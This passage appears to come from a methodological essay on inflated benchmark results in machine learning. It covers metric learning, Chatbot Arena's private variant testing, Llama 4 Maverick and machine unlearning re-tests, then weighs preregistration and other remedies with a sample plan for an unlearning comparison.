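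Metric learning, which trains a model to place similar images close together, had a similar history. Many papers reported more than twice the accuracy of the contrastive loss, a training rule from 2006. *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020) compared the contrastive loss with 13 other methods on three image datasets. Every method used the same network, 50 rounds of tuning on separate validation data and ten final training runs. The table shows how often an image's nearest neighbour belonged to the same class.

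| Dataset | Contrastive loss | Best of the other 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Birds | 68.1% | 67.7% |
| Cars | 81.8% | 85.5% |
| Products | 73.1% | 76.2% |

The old method scored highest on the bird benchmark. Newer methods still led on the car and product benchmarks by more than noise would explain, but their relative improvement was about 4%, whereas papers had claimed more than 100%.

Musgrave and colleagues traced much of the exaggeration to published scores for the old method that were too low. Some of these scores seem to come from a 2016 paper whose code used only a tiny part of the information in each batch of images. Later authors copied those scores instead of running the old method properly. One widely cited paper also used a stronger starting network than competing methods did. Before any metric learning, that network scored 48.7% on bird images, compared with 41.1% for the network the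 other methods used.

An author who copies a low score from an earlier paper is not selecting among results. But Musgrave and colleagues also found that most papers in the field had no validation set. Authors checked test accuracy at intervals during training and reported the best value, which is selection among results. This was so common that many authors may have regarded it as normal procedure.

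### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

The third kind of failure can happen only when a developer is able to try many variants and publish one. Chatbot Arena is a public website where users compare answers from two anonymous language models and vote for the better one. Its operator, LMArena, turns the votes into a score for each model. On the usual scale for such scores, a 100-point lead means users would prefer the higher-scoring model about 64% of the time.

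Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, audited LMArena using records of about two million votes on 243 models. They also collected about 5,800 comparisons from the live site between January and March 2025 and searched them for unreleased models under false names. They found 27 from Meta, 10 from Google and none from academic laboratories. LMArena did not require developers to publish the scores of these private variants.

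Singh and colleagues argue that choosing the best of many variants inflates scores, and they simulated the effect. They report a gain of about 100 points for 10 variants in their summary, but about 50 points for 20 variants in their main text. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objects that the simulation draws scores from a bell curve whose width the researchers chose arbitrarily. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes.

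The disagreement is about how much the variants' scores differ. We can calculate the standard deviation that each estimate implies from the expected gain from picking the best of a given number of normal draws.

| Estimate | Variants | Gain | Implied standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues, summary | 10 | 100 | 65 |
| Singh and colleagues, main text | 20 | 50 | 27 |
| LMArena | 50 | 11 | 5 |

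With 3,000 votes between evenly matched models, voting noise alone gives a standard deviation of about 6 points. LMArena's figure is roughly what a developer would gain by submitting 50 identical models and keeping the one with the highest score. LMArena is right that this part of the gain fades as new users vote on the published model. A gain from real differences between variants would last, and LMArena considers it legitimate because a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. But a developer with 27 attempts has more chances to tune its model than a developer with one, and readers of the leaderboard could not see how many attempts each had made.

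Singh and colleagues also tested the effect on the live site. They submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. The confidence intervals overlap widely, as LMArena points out, so the gap is ordinary noise. But a developer who can discard the lower score benefits from noise too, so the overlap doesn't refute the argument. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. That gap is about 2.2 standard errors, so it probably reflects a real difference as well as luck.

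The two sides also dispute whether the policy was secret. LMArena says that it published its rules for testing unreleased models in March 2024, and that any developer may submit as many variants as the system can handle. Both sides have a stake in the dispute, since several of the paper's authors work at Cohere, which has models on the leaderboard, and LMArena was defending its product.

Singh and colleagues' audit establishes that some developers made many attempts and could withhold the results, which gave them a large opportunity to report selectively. Singh and colleagues never saw the final scores of other companies' private variants, so they can't show that Meta or Google published the highest-scoring one. They want every score published and suggest a limit of three private variants at a time. LMArena instead planned that if a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel,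 its score would be labeled "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in.

### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, soon after the private tests. The launch announcement, which Willison quotes in *llama 4*, gave an Arena score of 1,417 for an "experimental chat version" of the Maverick model. That version ranked second. Meta released a different version to the public, which ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

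The experimental version wrote longer answers with more formatting and emoticons, which voters tend to like. When LMArena's scores are adjusted for length and formatting, the experimental version falls from second to fifth. Style therefore explains only a small part of the gap to 32nd place, as far as this adjustment can measure it. Ranks also exaggerate the gap, because many models on the leaderboard have nearly equal scores.

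Meta had not broken an explicit rule and had called the model experimental, but heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that Meta did not say the score belonged to a different model from the one people could download. LMArena changed its policies and said, in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, that Meta should have made clear it had customised the model to appeal to voters. A Meta spokesperson replied that the company experiments with "all types of custom variants", according to a news report in the AI Incident Database.

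Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit". Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* reports him saying that the team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results". His account goes further than the audit because it describes what the team did and why, but it is brief, comes from one person, and does not list the variants or their scores. Meta had earlier denied a separate accusation that it had trained the models on test questions, and LeCun's quoted remarks do not contradict that denial.

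### Re-tests of unlearning methods

Published re-tests of unlearning methods mostly apply them to new tasks or score them in new ways. They seldom repeat the original experiment to check the result, so they provide little evidence about whether published leads were real. The closest case to a failed replication of a score is the fifth-placed entry in the 2023 competition, which the organisers could not reproduce.

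The *MUBox* review is the broadest of these re-tests. Li and colleagues ran 23 methods for image classifiers, using the original papers' settings, in six situations that included forgetting random images, whole classes and deliberately corrupted data. Even methods from leading conferences and the 2023 competition did well in some situations and badly in others. They did not retune the methods for each situation, so a bad result may mean only that the original settings did not suit the new task.

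They also checked what code and instructions were available for repeating the original experiments. Of the 49 papers they reviewed, 28 came with code, and 12 of those (about a quarter of all the papers) had full instructions for installing it, running it and changing the settings. Some of the code needed repairs before it would run.

Two other studies question how earlier papers compared methods. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) points out that earlier comparisons ignored whether a method could use the retain set. A method that can keep training on retain data has an advantage in preserving utility over one that sees only the forget set. The study therefore compares methods separately with and without that access, using 27 runs of each. *Are We Truly Forgetting?* (2025) re-evaluates leading methods on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. It reproduced the earlier accuracy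 scores, and the unlearned models came close to retrained ones on that measure. But their internal representations still held much of what they should have forgotten, which the accuracy scores did not measure.

*Unlearning for Federated Online Learning to Rank* (2025) is a self-described reproducibility study of search systems that learn from many users' devices. FedEraser stands out on one of its two metrics and fine-tuning on the other. The metrics again disagree, but this doesn't show that an earlier lead was false.

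Two results from earlier sections are the closest parallels to the recommender and metric-learning cases. Wang and colleagues found that well-tuned gradient ascent could compete with newer methods. When Cadet and colleagues gave every method 300 tuning trials, plain fine-tuning tied for first on accuracy. Both results suggest that some published leads over simple methods depend on the simple methods being poorly tuned. Neither shows that an author tuned a rival method well and then hid the result.

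### Which lessons apply to unlearning

Some features of unlearning research make false benchmark leads easier to catch. Most papers come from small teams that use public datasets, many of which release their code, and a run on a one-billion-parameter model takes little compute. A sceptical reader can repeat a TOFU comparison without a company's permission or votes from thousands of people. The field also has no dominant leaderboard whose operator lets a few large companies test in private.

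Cheap runs make selection easier too. An author could test 27 variants of a new method for about $5, using the multiverse design's assumptions of 15 minutes per run and $0.68 per hour. Singh and colleagues could count Meta's private variants because the models had to appear on a public site. An unlearning author's discarded variants never leave the author's computer, so outsiders cannot count them.

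The lack of an agreed score is a more serious weakness. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues found over 20 public datasets in recommender papers, most of them used in only one or two papers. Authors could satisfy reviewers by winning on one or two datasets and one or two measures. Unlearning authors have similar freedom, and each new paper uses its own set of baselines. When authors reuse published baseline scores, as some do, results from a poorly tuned version of GradDiff could carry over from paper to paper, as happened with the contrastive loss. A shared benchmark such as *OpenUnlearning* reduces this risk, provided that authors rerun the baselines instead of just copying its table.

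The findings above concern the opportunity for selective reporting, and there is very little direct evidence that it occurs in unlearning papers. None of the re-tests described here identified an unlearning author who omitted an unfavourable result, and the correction to SSD's code revealed a programming error, not a hidden result. This is only weak evidence that the practice is rare, because the studies reran methods, changed the measures or checked whether code existed, and were not designed to detect selective reporting.

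Reading the code more closely might reveal more, as it did for MCRec. A reviewer could check how each of the 28 published code collections in the *MUBox* review picks its epochs, seeds and settings, then compare that with what the paper discloses. Reviewers could also ask researchers directly about selective reporting. Bell and Kampman cite a survey of more than 2,000 psychologists in which 67% admitted to it. That percentage can't be applied to unlearning, where the incentives and methods differ, but rerunning the psychologists' experiments could not have revealed it.

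## The case for and against preregistration

A survey or code review can uncover selective reporting only after a paper is out. Preregistration creates evidence earlier, before researchers look at results. They deposit their hypotheses and analysis plan with a registry that dates the document, and anyone can later compare the paper with the plan.

A registered report goes further than preregistration, in that researchers submit their question and methods to a journal before running the experiment, and the journal decides whether to publish without knowing the results. *Registered reports* (Wiseman, Watt and Kornbrot, 2019) traces a prototype to a parapsychology journal of the mid-1970s, although the format is usually seen as recent.

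*Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* distinguishes two purposes of registration. Registering an experiment lets others discover it even if the results are never published, and registering the analysis plan shows which analyses the researchers chose beforehand. Neither requires predicting the results. *The preregistration revolution needs to distinguish between predictions and analyses* criticizes advocates for conflating registering a prediction with registering an analysis plan. An evaluator who ranks eight unlearning methods needs to register only the plan, and can commit to a scoring rule without predicting which method will rank first.

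### The argument for a dated plan

The standard case comes from *The preregistration revolution* (Nosek and colleagues, 2018) and runs as follows.

1. Science progresses partly by forming hypotheses from existing observations and testing them on new ones.
2. Researchers accept this distinction in principle but do not respect it in practice.
3. When they mistake an explanation devised afterwards for a successful prediction, their findings become less credible.
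4. Ordinary biases such as hindsight make the mistake hard to avoid.
5. Defining the question and the analysis before seeing the outcome prevents it.

The fourth premise is why good intentions are not enough. An author who decides to score fluency after reading gibberish outputs from rival methods may sincerely remember that fluency had always seemed the obvious metric.

The last step is the easiest to attack, because it works only if the researchers wrote a specific plan before seeing results and then followed it.

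### Fewer positive results

If preregistration restrains selective reporting, preregistered studies should confirm their hypotheses less often. *Preregistration in practice* summarises three comparisons from psychology.

| Comparison | Positive results, preregistered | Positive results, other studies |
|---|---|---|
| Scheel and colleagues (registered reports only) | 44% | 96% |
| Toth and colleagues | 48% | 66% |
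| Schäfer and Schwarz | 64% | 79% |

Schäfer and Schwarz also found a median effect size of 0.16 in preregistered publications, against 0.36 in the others.

The gap in the first row is too large to be noise, but it has several possible causes. Journals accept registered reports before the results exist, so they publish negative results that would otherwise go unpublished. Researchers may also have less room to adjust the analysis. They may choose this format for riskier hypotheses, which would produce more negative results even without selective reporting.

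The evidence for preregistration without advance acceptance is weaker. The samples in the other two rows mix ordinary preregistered studies with registered reports. *Preregistration in practice* matched 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 similar ones and did not find a lower share of positive results in the preregistered group. This weaker evidence is more relevant to unlearning authors, who can register a plan on their own but need a willing venue for a registered report.

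The constraints on registered reports do not seem to make them less original. According to *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability*, 353 researchers compared 29 registered reports with 57 standard papers on similar topics. They rated the registered reports much higher for rigour and found no difference in novelty or creativity.

### A retraction

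One study that supporters of preregistration cited has since been retracted. In it, Protzko and colleagues reported in 2023 that 16 new findings from social and behavioural science, obtained with preregistration and other recommended practices, replicated at a rate of 86%. *Registered report*, a survey of psychologists written before the retraction, cites the study as showing that such practices can drastically increase replication.

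*Nature Human Behaviour* retracted the paper in September 2024. The authors, who included Nosek and Nelson, had stated that their analyses were preregistered, but the journal found no preregistration for the analyses supporting the paper's main claim. The journal also objected that they had selected measures and analyses with knowledge of the data. The authors accepted that their statements about preregistration were wrong but disputed other criticisms.

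The retraction shows that a claim of preregistration means little until someone reads the plan. Reviewers and editors had accepted the claim in a paper about rigour by some of the best-known advocates of reform. The retraction is not evidence that preregistration fails. The study had no comparison group of findings obtained without the recommended practices, so even a sound version could not have shown that those practices caused the high rate.

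### Weak theory, exploration and vague plans

Szollosi and colleagues made the best-known case against preregistration in 2020. They argue that a statistical test is informative only if it maps well onto the theory behind it, and that preregistering the test does not improve a poor mapping. They also see little reason to expect preregistration to lead researchers to better theories. *Psychology needs to get tired of winning* calls reforms like preregistration necessary but not sufficient, because replicable findings do not necessarily add up to cumulative knowledge.

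Preregistration can commit an author to a bad score. If an author had registered the harmonic mean of memorisation and utility as the score for deletion on TOFU and followed the plan exactly, they could not have chosen a score after seeing the results, but GradDiff would still have won by over-unlearning. This problem is less serious for deletion in general, because reviewers can check whether a proposed score ranks the retrained reference first. Capability removal lacks this check, so a registered score could still be a guess.

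A second objection is that exploration is legitimate and that much good research has no hypothesis to register. Most work on a new unlearning method is of this kind, since it consists of trying things until something works. Preregistration need only cover the final comparison that the paper uses to claim that its method is better. Bell and Kampman note a debate over whether preregistration suits computational research at all, because nobody can predict good hyperparameters. They propose registering the search procedure instead of its outcome. Critics also doubt that exploratory and confirmatory work can be cleanly separated, and Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023), in *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, accept that the line is often blurry for good reason.

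Preregistration plans also vary in quality. *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations* compared 53 plans written with detailed instructions and an independent completeness check against 53 written in a loose format. The structured plans left less room for opportunistic choices, but they still left some. A plan such as "We will evaluate forgetting and utility on TOFU" would be loose, because it is compatible with nearly every ranking in the sections above.

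Researchers who have tried preregistration tend to like it. Sarafoglou, Kovacs and colleagues (2022), in *A survey on how preregistration affects the research workflow*, questioned 355 researchers, who mostly reported or expected better projects but also more work. However, 299 of them had already used preregistration, so the sample probably leans towards enthusiasts. *Qualitative study reveals perceived barriers and facilitators of preregistration in animal research* found in interviews that some animal researchers with no experience of preregistration feared they could not change a protocol that had stopped working, although changes are allowed if they are disclosed.

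### Trials in machine learning

Machine learning has tried registered reports on a small scale. In *The pre-registration experiment*, Bertinetto, Henriques and colleagues (2020) announced a NeurIPS workshop where reviewers would judge proposals with an experimental protocol but no results. They objected to a system that rewards beating the state of the art and leaves negative results unpublished, so that other groups repeat the same experiments. Authors ran their experiments after acceptance, and PMLR's *NeurIPS 2020 Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning* lists 23 full papers.

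The second NeurIPS edition, in 2021, produced far fewer papers. *Pre-registration in a nutshell*, the workshop's site, lists ten accepted proposals, with results due the following spring. Only three of the ten appear as full papers in dblp's *2nd Pre-Registration Workshop @ NeurIPS 2021, Virtual* (2021). The other seven teams may have run out of time, lost interest or published elsewhere. The workshops showed that reviewers can judge a machine-learning paper without a results table, but did not test whether the resulting papers were more reliable. None of the titles in either volume mentions unlearning.

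Hofman and colleagues proposed a lighter, two-phase template that needs no reviewers. Before training any model, researchers register the question, the data, the metrics and the baselines. After tuning but before using the test set, they register the final model, its seeds and hyperparameters, any changes to the first form, and whether they have already seen the test data. The second phase suits unlearning because researchers cannot know the best learning rate in advance but can choose one before the final scoring.

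Researchers observed six PhD students as each spent 90 minutes using the preregistration template on a prediction problem. Several had to be reminded that the form asked for a decision rather than a list of options to try. When asked what they would do if the test score were disappointing, three described going back to the test data, although they had just completed a procedure meant to prevent that. Six students are too few to estimate how common this is, but their answers suggest that people may fill in the form without understanding its purpose.

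By 2026, similar concerns had reached the analysis of AI agents, whose transcripts can run to hundreds of pages. In *Transect*, Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) present a tool that uses language models to label what an agent was doing at each point. They warn that evaluators have considerable freedom in choosing the judge model, rubric and unit of analysis. They advise fixing the list of labels before analysing runs for comparison. They also advise developing and testing the labels on separate transcripts, though the software does not enforce this.

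Pilditch and colleagues cite a related tool, Transluce's *Analysis Plans*, in which a plan is a program that selects transcripts and has a language model read them. Users can require their approval before each reading step runs. But the documentation describes the standard way of working as adding steps to the program and rerunning it, so an analyst can see one result before designing the next step. This gives readers a valuable record of how an analysis produced its findings, but despite the tool's name, it is not preregistration.

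### When running the experiment is cheap

The objection most specific to computing is that experiments are too cheap for a prior plan to matter. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, quotes Horton and colleagues as saying that when an experiment takes a dollar and 30 seconds, "it is hard to see what the benefit would be". Vaccaro replies that low cost makes a plan more necessary, because expense no longer discourages researchers from searching for a version that works. In a simulation of anchoring (the pull of an arbitrary number on later estimates), results ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative across 2,430 reasonable set-ups.

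Vaccaro considers ordinary machine-learning benchmarks safer because fixed test sets and standard metrics leave researchers few choices. Unlearning benchmarks are an exception, because researchers can still choose the formula, the floor and the tuning even when the questions are fixed.

A harder version of the objection is that nobody can verify that the plan came before the results. A date stamp proves only that the plan existed before the paper, and an author can run the whole comparison privately, pick the most flattering version and register it the next day. Vaccaro's template asks authors to disclose how many prompts and models they tried beforehand and to attest that data collection has not begun. Authors who wanted to hide earlier runs would then have to lie about them rather than just leave them out, which will deter some people, but the template still relies on their word.

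Because unlearning experiments are quick to repeat, researchers can also partly solve this problem by making the registered result depend on something that does not exist at the time of registration. The plan could take its training seeds from a lottery draw held a week later, or have a third party write new fictitious authors for TOFU after the registration date. In the earlier example of eight equally good methods and five independent metrics, a researcher who runs the comparison before registering has a 49% chance of finding a metric on which the new method wins. If the researcher registers that metric and repeats the comparison with the new seeds or data, the chance of a second win is 12.5%.

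Two loopholes remain. An author could register five private plans, each naming a different metric, and reveal only the one that succeeded, which brings the chance back to 49%. Registries such as OSF and AsPredicted let authors keep plans private until they choose to release them, so a conference would have to require public plans or a complete list. The second, more serious loophole is that fresh seeds guard against lucky wins but not against a scoring rule chosen to favour one method. Someone who chose to score only memorisation and utility after seeing GradDiff's wide lead on them would probably win again with any seeds.

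A date stamp alone therefore does not protect against a determined author. The objection is much weaker against the argument from hindsight, which concerns honest authors who would otherwise not notice that the results had shaped their choices.

### A sample plan for an unlearning comparison

This illustrative plan compares a new method with seven rivals on TOFU, using a one-billion-parameter model and a forget set of 20 authors.

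| Item | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Goal | Deletion. The claim under test is that the new method comes closer to the retrained reference than each of the seven rivals. |
| Primary metric | Extraction strength on the forget set, rescaled so that matching the reference scores 1 and a gap in either direction lowers the score. |
| Combining rule | Harmonic mean of the primary metric, the privacy score from four named attacks, and utility relative to the original model, capped at 1. |
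| Utility floor | 80% of the original model's utility, averaged over the final seeds. Methods below it stay in the table, marked as excluded. |
| Tuning budget | 27 settings per method on two training seeds. The combined score picks the setting. Each extra checkpoint examined counts as a setting. |
| Seeds | Ten new training seeds from a named lottery draw after registration, with one unlearning run on each. All methods start from the same ten models. Crashed runs score 0. |
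| Prompt set | 400 reworded forget-set questions, in a file attached to the plan. |
| Ties | One method beats another if the 95% interval for their average difference excludes zero and the difference exceeds 0.05. They are equivalent if the 90% interval lies within 0.05 of zero. Otherwise their order is undetermined. Methods that do not beat each other share a place. |
| Earlier results | A list of every comparison of these methods that the authors have run or read. |
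| Departures | A dated list of changes, with reasons and a note of whether the authors had seen final scores. The paper prints the rankings under the original and the revised plan. |

Tuning takes 432 unlearning runs (8 × 27 × 2), and the final comparison takes 80. At the rates assumed for the multiverse design, the 512 runs would cost about $87, not counting the training of the original and reference models.

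The row on earlier results matters because anyone writing this plan will already know some of those results. SimNPO scores 0.83 and the runner-up, UNDIAL, scores 0.66 when almost the same rule is applied to Dorna and colleagues' published scores, with their memorisation score in place of extraction strength. An author whose new method is a variant of SimNPO would know that the rule was likely to suit it. The author therefore has to defend the rule on the grounds that it fits the goal of deletion, and the plan should state that argument so that a sceptic can dispute it.

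Some of the numbers are still judgement calls. The margin of 0.05, for example, could reasonably be 0.03. Registering these numbers stops the authors from adjusting them later to rescue a result. The score also requires a retrained reference, so a developer without one could not use it for tuning.

### What other remedies can do

The argument for distrusting a published lead has four premises: several scoring rules are defensible, those rules rank methods differently, authors choose among them after seeing results, and authors don't report the rest. Remedies other than preregistration address different premises.

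| Remedy | Premise it blocks | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Shared code | None by itself | The authors may have discarded other settings, seeds and metrics |
| Released checkpoints | Unreported results, for any score a reader can compute | Discarded training runs stay hidden |
| Hidden test set run by a third party | Choosing the scoring after seeing results | The organisers' own rule may decide the winner |
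| Disclosure card | Unreported results, if the authors fill it in honestly | Nobody can check the entries |
| One preregistered plan | Choosing after seeing results | Another sensible rule may reverse the ranking |
| Multiverse fixed in advance | Choosing after seeing results, and unreported results | The authors may pick a convenient grid |

Shared code is the remedy that machine learning has adopted most widely, but it does the least to address selective reporting. Vaccaro objects that it makes only the published analysis reproducible and leaves reviewers to search for the alternatives. It does make that search possible, though. *OpenUnlearning*'s code, for instance, lets a sceptic rerun its methods under another rule.

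When authors release their checkpoints, anyone can apply a new metric, prompt set or floor to the same models without repeating the unlearning runs, so an author gains little by hiding an unfavourable score. For the choice of metric, this is arguably better than preregistration because it works regardless of when the author made that choice. However, the checkpoints don't show how many settings the author tried for each method.

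Evaluation by a third party with a hidden test set, as in the 2023 and 2025 competitions, gives the strongest protection against flexible analysis and selective reporting by authors. The organisers still have to choose the scoring formula and the data, so they should publish the component scores too. Someone also has to pay for the computing and write new test material once the old set leaks.

Disclosure cards are short standard forms on which researchers report details such as the tuning budget, the number of seeds and every metric computed. They resemble the model cards and reproducibility checklists that Hofman and colleagues discuss, which are meant to make reporting transparent but do not necessarily change how researchers plan their work. Filling in a card takes almost no effort and would clear up many unintended ambiguities. Incentives could encourage more researchers to use them.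 Bell and Kampman report that after one journal began awarding badges for open practices, the share of its papers with public data rose from 3% to 39%.

No remedy in the table removes the first premise, since several scoring rules will remain defensible until researchers find good reasons to prefer one. A multiverse analysis fixed in advance comes closest to addressing the second premise, because it measures how much the ranking depends on the scoring rule, which registering a single rule would not show. Vaccaro recommends registering the set of models, prompts and settings, and the method for summarising them. Such a plan could easily include a grid like *SafetyRepro*'s.

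Researchers can identify some bad combinations only by running them. Liu, Althoff and Heer (2023), in *Approximation and Progressive Display of Multiverse Analyses*, note that analysts often revise a multiverse after models fail to converge or fit badly, and they build software to help analysts do this early. In an unlearning comparison, the freedom to revise would let an author drop the universes in which the new method collapsed. A registered grid therefore needs an exclusion rule that doesn't depend on which method benefits, such as dropping a universe only if the retrained reference fails to rank first in it.
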